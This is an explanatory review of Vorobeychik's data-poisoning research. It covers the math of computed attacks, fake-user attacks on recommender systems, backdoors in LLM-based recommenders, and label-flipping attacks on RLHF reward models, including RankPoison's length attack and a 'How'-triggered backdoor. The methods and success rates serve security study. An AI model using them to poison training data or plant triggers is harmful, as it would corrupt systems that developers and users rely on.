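# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik's research on data poisoning attacks

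## Data poisoning before 2016 and how an attack is computed

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model serves an attacker's goal. A machine-learning system learns from examples, which often come from strangers such as customers who rate films, email users who mark messages as spam, and people who compare a chatbot's answers. Anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the trained model. Researchers who study poisoning measure how much influence an attacker can gain and how little data the attack requires.

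Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, has worked on data poisoning with various co-authors since 2016. His background is in game theory and security. According to his university faculty page, *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*, he received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2008 and was an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University from 2013 until 2018, when he moved to St. Louis. In the abstract of his 2017 talk, *The Art and Science of Adversarial Machine Learning*, he wrote that an opponent can evade a spam or malware detector or degrade the data used to train it. All the research in that talk was about evasion.

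The poisoning papers deal with three kinds of learner. Collaborative filtering predicts a user's ratings from the ratings of many users, and shops and film sites use it to make recommendations. A common version treats the ratings as a large, mostly empty table and fills it in by assuming that a few hidden factors explain everybody's taste. Linear regression predicts a number, such as a price, as a weighted sum of input features. Training picks the weights that minimize the squared errors on the training data. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score outcomes by how much people would prefer them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, often a chatbot, to score well on the reward model, so errors in the scores can affect how that model behaves. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists preference alignment,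 the training stage that includes RLHF, among the points where an attacker can poison a language model.

### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a book-length introduction to the field, Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu (2018) classify attacks by when they happen. In a decision-time attack, which most of the literature calls evasion, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it gets through the filter. In a poisoning or training-time attack, the attacker modifies the training dataset. The book has one chapter on attacks and one on defences for each type.

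In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants behaviour during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, and later submits an input with that trigger, such as a photograph of a face wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. The model works as it should on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Attacks can also be divided by the attacker's aim. An availability attack disrupts a model's predictions in general, while an integrity attack changes its predictions about chosen targets. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with a street-sign classifier. An availability attack makes the classifier generally confuse stop signs with speed limit signs. An integrity attack makes it misread one particular stop sign but leaves it correct on nearly all the others, so its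 owner is much less likely to notice.

Any report of an attack's damage needs to include the attack budget, which is the most data the attacker may add or change, usually given as a percentage of the training set. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% as small, but for a public website with millions of users, 10% would mean hundreds of thousands of fake accounts.

Much of this research also assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the learning algorithm or model architecture and the training data, though few real attackers know that much. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) concede that an attacker generally wouldn't know the training data. They assume it anyway because it gives a worst-case analysis, and because an attacker without the real data could collect a substitute set from the same source and plan the attack on that. In *Data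 Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), including Vorobeychik, appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows how your system works and keep only the key secret. The analogy is loose because a recommender has no key, but the practical argument still applies. Insiders can leak an algorithm and its settings, and an operator who counts on the attacker's ignorance will underestimate the attack.

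### From fake profiles to an optimization problem

Researchers in the 2000s designed their attacks on recommender systems by hand. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added between 25 and 100 fake users to a large set of film ratings. The fake users gave a film a very high rating to "push" it or a low rating to "nuke" it. In the simplest version, they rated all the other films at random, around a mean of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They rated so many because the recommenders discounted the similarity between users who had few films in common, so a fake user with few ratings would have had little influence. O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that fake users could raise and lower predicted ratings in this way.

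An attacker who designs profiles by hand needs only broad statistics about the ratings, which makes the threat realistic but also makes the attack a poor test of a system. Li and colleagues object that nobody can tune a hand-made profile to a specific algorithm, so a system that withstands one may still fail against a better-designed attack. They instead write the attacker's goal as a formula and compute the data that achieve it.

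Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview from 2023, gives a structure that most poisoning attacks share. Slightly simplified, it is:

maximize U(θ(δ)) over δ, where θ(δ) is the θ that minimizes L(θ, δ)

The attacker's change to the data, δ, has one number for each quantity the attacker may alter and must stay within the budget. The training loss L measures the model's error on the changed data. Training adjusts the parameters θ, and θ(δ) denotes their final values. The attacker's utility U is the model's error on clean data in an availability attack, or it might be the predicted rating of one film in an integrity attack. Vorobeychik also subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

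This is a bilevel optimization problem, one whose objective depends on the solution to a second optimization problem, here the learner's training. The attacker can influence θ only by choosing training data.

### The implicit gradient

Suppose the attacker has some δ and wants to improve it slightly. They need to know how U changes with δ, and for that they need to know how the trained parameters change with δ. Most models have no formula for θ(δ); only a training run produces it. The way round this uses a fact about finished training. At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so

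∇θL(θ(δ), δ) = 0

where ∇θL is the list of slopes of L, one for each parameter. The learner retrains on whatever data it gets, so the equation holds for every δ, and its left side stays at zero when δ changes. But a small change in δ affects that left side by two routes. The data enter the loss directly, and the parameters also move in response. The two effects have to cancel:

d(∇θL)/dδ + H · dθ/dδ = 0

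Rearranging gives the implicit gradient, the rate at which trained parameters change with the training data:

dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ · d(∇θL)/dδ

The term d(∇θL)/dδ measures how the gradient of the loss changes as the data change, with the parameters held fixed. H is the Hessian of L in θ, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The minus sign appears because the parameters move against the gradient that the new data create. The chain rule then gives the derivative the attacker needs, dU/dδ, as the gradient of U in θ multiplied by dθ/dδ.

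Training finds the parameters that minimize the loss, and poisoned data shift that minimum. The minimum hardly moves in directions where the loss curves steeply, but the same poisoned data can move it a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Poisoning is therefore most effective on the parameters that the clean data constrain least.

A simple case is a learner that estimates the average of n numbers by minimizing ½Σ(θ − xᵢ)². The attacker adds δ to one of the numbers. The Hessian is n, the derivative of the gradient with respect to δ is −1, and the formula gives dθ/dδ = 1/n. Adding 10 to one number out of 100 therefore raises the average by 0.1. Adding 10,000 raises it by 100, which is why an attacker's budget usually has to limit the size of the changes as well as the number of altered points.

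The attacker trains the model, computes the gradient, moves δ a short way in the direction that raises U, trims any value over the limit, and repeats these steps until U stops rising.

### The first computed attacks

Computer security researchers were already studying poisoning by 2006, but according to Biggio and colleagues, the earlier studies covered only simple anomaly detectors. Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Training it involves constraints, so they derived the gradient from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which replace the plain zero-slope condition in constrained problems. This gradient is valid only while every training point keeps its status as on, inside or outside the margin, so they took small fixed steps and re-solved the training problem after each one.

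They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. The attack started with one mislabeled image, such as a 7 labeled "1", and then adjusted its pixels. In the runs they show, that single image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% already includes the effect of the wrong label, so the rise comes from adjusting the pixels. The image also looked more ambiguous afterwards, because the foot of the 7 had straightened towards a 1. The training set was tiny, though, and results varied a good deal between runs.

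Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, applied the method to feature selection, the step that decides which inputs a model will use. One of their targets was LASSO, linear regression with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. On a task of detecting malicious PDF files, LASSO's choice of features became almost random when poisoned samples made up less than 5% of the training set. They also describe an integrity version of the attack, in which the attacker steers the selection towards features that are easy to fake later to evade the model. They cite a 2014 paper by Li and Vorobeychik as evidence that careless feature selection makes a classifier easier to evade.

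Mei and Zhu (2015) gave the general treatment in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. They stated the bilevel problem for any learner that meets certain conditions, derived the implicit gradient from the KKT conditions, and worked through three cases. In one, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The computed attack achieved this by changing the data by a total of 232 on their scale, compared with 390 for the obvious method of setting that word's frequency to zero in every email. The attack assumes that the attacker can edit the features of every email in the training set, which is far more access than a spammer has.

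In Mei and Zhu's regression example, the best attack depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. The data are the number of days each year, from 1900 to 2000, that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. The fitted line falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If effort is the sum of squared changes, their formula lowers the figure for 1900 by about five days, raises the figure for 2000 by about five, and shifts the years between in proportion. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record by roughly 170 days. Both attacks flatten the line, but anybody who looked at the data would notice the 170-day change, and probably nobody would notice the smaller ones.

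*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) describes a decision-time attack in the sense of the 2018 book, despite its title, though it is often grouped with poisoning research, including by Li and colleagues. An autoregressive model forecasts the next value of a series from the last few. The attacker falsifies those recent values, such as natural gas prices, and the forecaster applies a fixed model to them. Because no training takes place after the attack, there is no inner problem to solve, which makes the attack much easier to compute than a poisoning attack.

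### Where the method strains

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Mei and Zhu avoid this difficulty by requiring that the training loss be convex (shaped like a single valley) and that the attacker be able to change the data by small amounts. Linear regression with falsified numbers meets both requirements.

Large neural networks do not meet the conditions this derivation assumes. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. The loss also has many minima, so θ(δ) is not unique, and a retrained network may reach a different minimum for reasons unrelated to the poison. Where the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. Engineers also often stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so the equation behind the derivation is only roughly true. Cinà and colleagues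 describe one response, back-gradient descent, which traces the attacker's objective backwards through the steps of training and does not assume that training has converged. It takes less computation but needs a smooth objective, and in 2022 they still thought it unclear whether availability attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

Even for simple models, the attacker's optimization problem usually has many local maxima, and the loop climbs to whichever is nearest. A computed attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the harm a fully informed attacker can do, so the phrase "worst case" in these papers is slightly too strong.

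The requirement of small changes excludes label flipping, which reverses recorded answers without changing the items themselves, because an answer has only two possible values and there is no gradient between them. Mei and Zhu left such discrete changes to future work. These changes became central once Vorobeychik and his co-authors began studying reward models, which are trained largely on people's choices between two options.

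## 2016: the attack on recommendation systems

In 2016 Vorobeychik and Bo Li, his colleague at Vanderbilt, worked with Yining Wang and Aarti Singh of Carnegie Mellon University to apply this method to collaborative filtering. They wanted to know how far a well-informed attacker could shift a recommender's predictions by registering fake users, and whether the fake users could pass for real ones. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

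### Two ways to fill in a table of ratings

Li and colleagues attacked two learning algorithms that fill in the empty cells of a table of ratings, M. The table has a row for each of m users and a column for each of n items.

Alternating minimization gives each user i a short list of numbers uᵢ, called factors, and each item j a list vⱼ of the same length. The predicted rating is uᵢ·vⱼ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The lists are the rows of two matrices, U and V, and training minimizes

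Σ(Mᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + 2λ_U‖U‖² + 2λ_V‖V‖²

The sum runs over the known ratings, and ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. The constants λ_U and λ_V set the strength of the regularization, a penalty that keeps the factors small. Finding U and V together is hard, but finding either one is easy when the other is fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates between solving for U and solving for V until both change little. The result may not be the best solution.

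Nuclear norm minimization works on the completed table X directly and minimizes

Σ(Mᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)² + 2λ‖X‖*

The nuclear norm ‖X‖* is the sum of the table's singular values, each of which measures how strongly one underlying pattern of taste contributes to the table. Penalizing this sum drives many of the singular values to zero, so only a few patterns remain. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, but solving it takes much more computation.

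### What the attacker may do, and what they want

The attacker can add αm fake users, where α is the attack budget. Each fake user rates at most B items, with ratings between −Λ and Λ. The attack does not change the real ratings.

Li and colleagues define three objectives. In the availability attack, the attacker maximizes the squared difference between the poisoned and clean models' predictions, summed over the empty cells. In the integrity attack, the attacker chooses target items, gives each a weight, and maximizes the weighted sum of all real users' predicted ratings for them. A negative weight demotes an item. The hybrid objective is μ₁ times the availability objective plus μ₂ times the integrity objective. If μ₁ is negative, the attacker can avoid notice by promoting an item while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

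### Gradient ascent on fake ratings

The first method, projected gradient ascent, runs the train-and-adjust loop described earlier on the fake ratings. The attacker starts by choosing B random items for each fake user and giving them random ratings. After each adjustment, the attacker resets any rating outside ±Λ to the nearest limit.

In Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses B items at random, then keeps them fixed and optimizes only the ratings, because there are too many possible sets of B items to search.

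To find the implicit gradient, they start from the condition that each item's factors satisfy once alternating minimization has converged:

λ_V vⱼ = Σ(Mᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)uᵢ + Σ(M̃ᵢⱼ − ũᵢ·vⱼ)ũᵢ

The first sum covers the real users who rated item j and the second covers the fake ones, whose ratings and factors carry a tilde. (Differentiating the training objective actually gives 2λ_V on the left, which only rescales the regularization.) With all the users' factors held fixed, the item's factors respond to one fake rating like this:

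∂vⱼ/∂M̃ᵢⱼ = (λ_V I + Sⱼ)⁻¹ ũᵢ

Here I is the identity matrix and Sⱼ is the sum of the matrices uuᵀ for everyone, real or fake, who rated the item.

The paper and the version in the conference proceedings both print this formula with uᵢ, a real user's factors, in place of ũᵢ. That can't be right, because the condition above multiplies the fake rating M̃ᵢⱼ only by ũᵢ. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) rederived the formula with the fake user's factors in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. The paper's appendix also has them in the matching formula for the nuclear norm, so this is probably a misprint.

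Even with the right symbol, the gradient is approximate because it treats the real users' factors as constants. In training, a change in vⱼ alters the factors of everyone who rated item j, which in turn alters the factors of the other items they rated. The approximation amounts to deleting every entry of the Hessian that links a user to an item. The attacker then needs to invert only small matrices, but the gradient omits these indirect effects.

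Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, measured how much such shortcuts weaken an attack. They traced the attacker's objective backwards through training on synthetic data with 900 real and 100 fake users. Tracing all 100 training steps put the target item in the top ten for 57% of users, compared with 37% when they traced only the last five. On real data from Gowalla, a service where people checked in at places they visited, the 2016 shortcut usually gave much weaker attacks than tracing a tenth of the training. Longer tracing mostly didn't help when they computed the attack on a neural network instead.

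### A worked example with one factor

Suppose each user and item has a single factor. Four real users with factor 1 rate an item 0.8, and λ_V is 1. The condition becomes v = 4(0.8 − v), so v = 3.2/5 = 0.64. The predicted rating for any user with factor 1 is also 0.64, which is below 0.8 because regularization pulls v towards zero.

Now a fake user with factor 1 rates the item −2. The item's factor falls to (3.2 − 2)/6 = 0.20, so one fake account cuts the predicted rating by more than two thirds. The derivative of the item's factor with respect to the fake rating is 1/6, and a fake rating of +2 would have raised the factor to 0.87. If 400 real users had rated the item instead of four, the same −2 would have moved the factor only from 0.798 to 0.791. A few fake users can therefore change an item's factor most when the item has few ratings.

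The misprint matters if the fake user's factor is −1, meaning their tastes are the reverse of everyone else's. A low rating from such a user counts in the item's favour, so their −2 raises the item to 5.2/6 = 0.87. The correct derivative is −1/6, but the printed formula, with a real user's factor of 1, gives +1/6, so an attacker using it would push the rating in the wrong direction.

The attacker can't set the fake user's factor directly, because training fits it to the ratings. A fake user who rated only this item, at −2, would get a negative factor, and the attack would backfire. To prevent this, the attacker has to make the fake user's tastes look ordinary by rating other items too.

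### The nuclear norm

The nuclear norm has a corner wherever a singular value is zero, just as the absolute value |x| has one at x = 0. A low-rank table has many zero singular values, so the usual zero-slope condition doesn't apply. Li and colleagues use the subdifferential instead, which is the set of all slopes that fit at a corner. For every fake rating, this gives

M̃ᵢⱼ = ũᵢᵀ(D + λI)vⱼ + λwᵢⱼ

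where D holds the singular values, ũᵢ and vⱼ now come from the singular value decomposition of the table, and wᵢⱼ is the slack that the corner allows. For one fake user, these are linear equations in ũᵢ, and they may have no exact solution or infinitely many. The authors add a small penalty on the size of ũᵢ, which guarantees exactly one solution, and differentiate that. They treat the items' factors in the same way and again hold the real users' factors fixed. Their derivative for each singular value is 1 divided by the product of a user factor and an item factor, so it becomes enormous when either is close to zero.

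### Fake users who resemble real ones

Real people don't choose films at random, so the profiles from gradient ascent look odd. The second method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, draws fake users from a probability distribution that favours profiles which are both realistic and harmful:

p(M̃ | M) ∝ exp(−Σ(M̃ᵢⱼ − ξⱼ)²/2σⱼ² + βR)

The first term penalizes ratings far from the item's mean ξⱼ, measured against its variance σⱼ² among real users. The constant β weights the attacker's objective R, so a larger β makes the profiles more effective but also more conspicuous.

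Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly, because R depends on a training run. The algorithm instead takes repeated steps along the gradient of log p and adds random noise to each one, so that it explores the likely profiles rather than converging on a single peak. At the end it keeps each fake user's B ratings with the largest absolute values and clips them to ±Λ, so the optimization also influences which items the fake users rate. The imitation is fairly crude, though, because the formula for realism treats a person's ratings as independent. It doesn't reflect, for example, that someone who loves one horror film will probably like others.

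### The MovieLens experiments

Li and colleagues used MovieLens, a public dataset of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They kept only users who had rated at least 20 films and shifted the ratings to a scale of −2 to 2. For the slower nuclear norm learner, they used a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films. Their baseline was a uniform attack, in which fake users give random ratings to random films.

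In the availability attack, gradient ascent disturbed the predictions most, the Langevin sampler slightly less, and both did more damage than the baseline. The integrity attack targeted a random film with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. An attacker aiming only to lower this rating could bring it down to about −0.3. One who also tried to keep the other predictions unchanged got it to about −0.1. The nuclear norm results were similar.

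The paper reports availability damage as the root mean square error (RMSE) between the poisoned and clean models' predictions. This does not directly measure accuracy against the ratings people gave. The clean model is wrong about many films, so some of the changes may have been improvements. The figures show that the predictions are unstable, but only a comparison with held-out ratings could show how much worse the recommendations became.

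The authors checked whether the fake users stood out by running a paired t-test on which films real and fake users had rated. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups chose films in the same way. The test found a significant difference for fake users made by gradient ascent (p < 0.05), but not for those made by the sampler at β = 0.6 (p of about 0.7). This is weak evidence that the sampler's users are hard to detect, because a high p-value means only that this test found no significant difference, and the authors had chosen β partly by looking at the same p-value.

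Fang and colleagues ran a harder test of both methods, using Yelp reviews from 11,534 users and trying to get a target business into people's top ten recommendations. For each attack, they trained a classifier on 800 real and 800 fake users, then removed everyone it flagged. The table shows the share of real users who had the target in their top ten, which was about 0.15% without an attack.

| Attack | 0.5% fake users | 1% fake users | 5% fake users |
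|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, no detector | 16.2% | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Gradient ascent, with detector | 0.6% | 11.4% | 40.8% |
| Langevin sampler, no detector | 17.6% | 41.0% | 64.3% |
| Langevin sampler, with detector | 2.8% | 15.9% | 42.2% |

Imitating real users helped the attacker, most clearly at small budgets, but the detector still removed most of the sampler's effect at those budgets. The test favours the defender, because a real defender would rarely have 800 labeled examples of an attack before facing it.

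### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS published six reviews of the paper by Li and colleagues. Three reviewers thought it assumed an attacker who knew too much about the algorithm or about every user's ratings. The authors replied that security research should consider worst cases. The only reviewer who claimed expert confidence accepted this, but added that the most powerful attacks require the fewest capabilities.

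The same reviewer called the uniform attack a "strawman". An attacker who wants to promote a film would have the fake users rate it, but the uniform attack picks films at random. If each fake user rates 25 of 27,000 films, only about one in a thousand will rate the target. Another reviewer worried that gradient ascent also draws its items at random. This is a problem for integrity attacks, because under the paper's approximation a fake user who hasn't rated the target contributes nothing to the gradient.

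*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by having every fake user rate the target in every attack. It tested the attacks on a neural network recommender, which the 2016 attack was not designed for. With 5% fake users on a small MovieLens dataset, the share of people who saw the target in their top ten rose from 0.25% to 0.78% with random filler ratings and to 0.90% with the 2016 gradient ascent. On a larger one, gradient ascent did worse than random filler, at 0.60% against 0.69%, and it fell to 0.40% when the attacker could see only 30% of the ratings. At least for this recommender, the reviewers were right on both points. Most of the effect came from rating the target, and the optimization added little when the attacker assumed the wrong model.

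The expert reviewer also noticed that in availability attacks the optimized profiles did little better than random ones until 10% or even 15% of profiles were fake. On the full MovieLens dataset, 10% is almost 14,000 accounts. This is a strong objection to the availability attack, but it doesn't apply to promotion, which is also the attack with an obvious commercial motive. In Fang and colleagues' Yelp experiment, 0.5% is 58 fake users, and without a detector they got the target recommended to 16% of real users.

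### Attackers who know less

Later researchers mostly dropped the assumption of full knowledge. The usual approach is to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the real recommender, and compute the attack on it. Huang and colleagues did this with a neural network, and their attack reached 0.92% of users when they knew 30% of the ratings and 0.99% when they knew them all. It also worked when the target network had a different number of layers from the surrogate. Tang and colleagues found that attacks computed on a factor model transferred to several other kinds of recommender with only 1% fake users. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes methods that estimate missing or noisy ratings with a probabilistic model, and some that need no access to the ratings at all.

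The threat extends beyond public datasets. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), researchers have carried out such attacks experimentally on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, and Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported suffering them.

Attackers now have better tools for imitating real users, too. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, and steer it towards profiles that promote the target. Like the Langevin sampler, the method tries to make these profiles both effective and realistic, but it uses a much richer model of real users. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, use one AI agent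 to direct others, which adapt their fake profiles during the attack. With the same budgets, this attack promoted targets better than earlier ones and made representative detectors less effective.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model to process item descriptions and often pictures. Fake ratings alone have limited influence on these systems. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the text or only the image also tends to fail, because the unchanged part limits how much the model's interpretation of the item shifts. Their attack edits both together so that the target resembles popular products. On average, it put target items in the top 20 for 73% of users, 52 percentage points more than the strongest earlier attack. The attacker doesn't need the recommender's parameters but must know which public models it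 was probably built from.

Poisoned training data can also strengthen attacks that change an item's text. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), small wording changes did little on their own. Adding random fake profiles helped somewhat, and adding fake profiles computed on a surrogate model helped most on all three datasets.

Other systems give each item a code of a few tokens and have a language model write the code of the next item a user might want. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacked such recommenders, built on small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker sees only the system's recommendations and can add fake purchase histories. Each history ends with a popular item followed by the target, which creates a backdoor: the model learns to recommend the target to people who have just bought the popular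 item. In one example, the poisoned model gave shoppers who had looked at a digital caliper a particular metal clamp as their first recommendation, though the clamp had not been in the clean model's top 50.

On a dataset of industrial products, fake histories that made up 0.5% of the training data raised the target's presence in the top ten by 36.7 percentage points among users who had met the trigger. The best competing method raised it by 22.7 points. Recommendations for other users hardly changed. A standard detector set to flag 1% of real users caught at most 1.2% of the fake users on any dataset.

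Zhang and colleagues choose the items before the trigger by querying the recommender, a step that helps more in some cases than in others. At a 1% budget on office products, histories with random items before the trigger raised the target's presence by 33.5 points, compared with 33.9 for histories with optimized items. On the industrial data at the same budget, random histories raised it by 43.3 points with the trigger and 0.1 without it.

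## 2023 to 2026: attacks on learning from human preferences

Starting in 2023, Vorobeychik worked on attacks against reward models with Junlin Wu, also of Washington University in St. Louis; Jiongxiao Wang and Chaowei Xiao of the University of Wisconsin–Madison; and others. Companies train these models on comparisons, which they collect by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer.

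Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, explain why preference data are easy to corrupt. Companies often recruit annotators over the internet and know little about them. People also disagree honestly about which answer is better, so a reviewer who finds an odd choice can't tell whether it is malicious. Annotators normally can only choose between answers, not edit them, so the attacker is limited to label flipping, a restriction that fake users who rate films don't face.

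A few annotators can have a lot of influence. One publicly available safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs came from only 70 annotators. If each did an equal share of the work, four of them would control nearly 6% of the labels.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to connect a reward model's scores with people's choices. If R(x) is the score of outcome x, the probability that a person prefers y to x is

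P(y ≻ x) = e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y))

This depends only on the gap R(y) − R(x). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing

L = −Σ log P(recorded choice)

Suppose people compare an outcome with the same rival 100 times and it wins 10. The best estimate of the reward gap between them is ln(10/90) ≈ −2.2. If an attacker flips 60 of the outcome's 90 losses, it has 70 wins and the gap becomes ln(70/30) ≈ +0.85. Just 41 flips would put it ahead. An attacker who could only add fake comparisons would need 81 to put it ahead, because a flip removes a loss as well as adding a win.

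In this example, each outcome has its own score, which depends only on the comparisons that include that outcome. A neural reward model instead calculates the score from the text of an answer, so flipping a label also changes the scores of similar answers. Both attacks below rely on this.

### RankPoison: making a chatbot long-winded

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. Companies charge for language models by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers cost users more. They also wanted the chatbot to stay about as safe as before, because a sudden rise in harmful answers would give the attack away. Wang, Wu and colleagues first posted the work in November 2023 as *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, and presented it in 2024 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

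Their method, RankPoison, first picks out the comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer. Among these, it keeps the ones where a clean reward model scores the two answers most alike, up to 25% of the training set. It then flips the labels of those with the largest difference in length. The second step limits the damage to safety. Under the clean model, flipping a label changes the training loss by exactly the gap between the two scores, so flipping a close comparison has little effect on what the new model learns about harm.

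Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in the 330,000-pair safety dataset and trained LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the result.

| | No attack | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The random attack also flipped only comparisons that the shorter answer had won, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the second and third steps. Harmful answers still rose by a third under RankPoison, more than the paper's description of "good safety alignment performance" suggests. Without the second step, answers averaged 116 tokens and 16.7% were harmful.

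Poisoning changed the reward model surprisingly little. On test comparisons, the clean model scored the longer answer higher 41.5% of the time and the poisoned one 50.2%, so the attack mostly removed a leaning towards short answers. Reinforcement learning with the poisoned model then produced answers that were 36% longer. However, a reward model's preference for length did not reliably predict the length of the chatbot's answers. Among reward models trained for different lengths of time, the one that most often favoured longer answers produced the chatbot with the shortest answers.

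RankPoison failed when the attacker could flip only 1% of labels, and needed about 3% to succeed. At 5%, the attacker flips around 16,500 labels, about the number that three or four of the 70 annotators would supply. Those annotators would do less damage than the experiment suggests, because RankPoison picks the best comparisons to flip from the whole dataset, and each annotator sees only a share of it.

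The method also worked in some other settings. It lengthened 73.7% of answers on a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, but only 50.2% on OPT-6.7B, an older model. When the aim was instead to add exclamation marks, it raised their frequency in answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor triggered by the word "How". Earlier attackers had added rare strings such as "SUDO" to prompts, which an annotator can't do and a reviewer might spot. Many questions already begin with "How", so the attacker only has to flip the labels on those. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of prompts with the trigger and 54.4% of prompts without it. The backdoor also affected prompts without the trigger, where answers grew by 14% on average and the share that were harmful rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

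### Promoting and demoting a chosen outcome

Wu and colleagues studied integrity attacks on reward models in general, including ones that score robot movements or products. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Their attacker may flip at most B labels and wants to promote a target outcome c, which means

maximize P(R(c) ≥ R(x)) over δ, where the reward model's parameters θ minimize L(θ, δ)

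Here δ records which labels the attacker flips, and x is an outcome drawn at random from those the model will meet. With several targets, the attacker adds up their probabilities. To demote a target, the attacker minimizes the same quantity. (The paper prints "argmax" for the inner problem, but L is a loss, so training minimizes it.)

The attacker doesn't know which outcomes the model will meet later, so Wu and colleagues replace them with a sample from the training data. Their theorem gives a sample size at which this is safe. If the reward functions have dimension d and the sample contains more than

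(64/ε²) · (2(d + 1) ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

outcomes, the best attack against the sample is within ε of the best attack against the true distribution, with probability at least 1 − γ. The sample size grows only in proportion to d, but the constants are large. With ten features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 700,000 outcomes, far more than any of their experiments used.

The proof is also narrower in scope than the experiments. Its main lemma assumes the set of reward functions is a vector space, so the sum of any two is also in the set. Linear models satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because representing the sum of two usually takes a larger network. The theorem also concerns the best possible attack, which neither of the paper's methods is guaranteed to find.

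Their first method adapts the implicit gradient to labels. The probability in the objective jumps whenever two outcomes swap places, so they replace it with the target's score minus the average score, which changes smoothly. They also let each flip take any value between −1 and 1, compute the gradient, and flip the B labels with the largest values. Because the attacker doesn't know the random starting point of the victim's training, they average the results over many randomly initialized networks. Their pseudocode lists no training before the gradient step, although the implicit gradient formula assumes training has converged.

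The second method, rank-by-distance, needs no gradient. To promote a target, the attacker flips the B comparisons whose losers are closest to it. To demote a target, the attacker does the same with winners. Vorobeychik and his coauthors tried three measures of distance: between the outcomes' raw features, between a trained model's internal representations of them, and between their scores.

### What the attacks achieved

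In each domain, the authors promoted the outcome that the clean model scored lowest, which is the hardest one to promote. The table gives the best result for promotion.

| Data | Labels flipped | Success | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% | Only rank-by-distance tried |
| Simulated robot: Hopper | 10% | about 90% | Gradient |
| Simulated robots: Reacher, Walker | 10% | just over 50% | Gradient |
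| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% | About equal |
| Amazon ratings, neural network | 5% | 100% | Rank-by-distance |
| Amazon ratings, linear model | 10% | 100% | Gradient, slightly |

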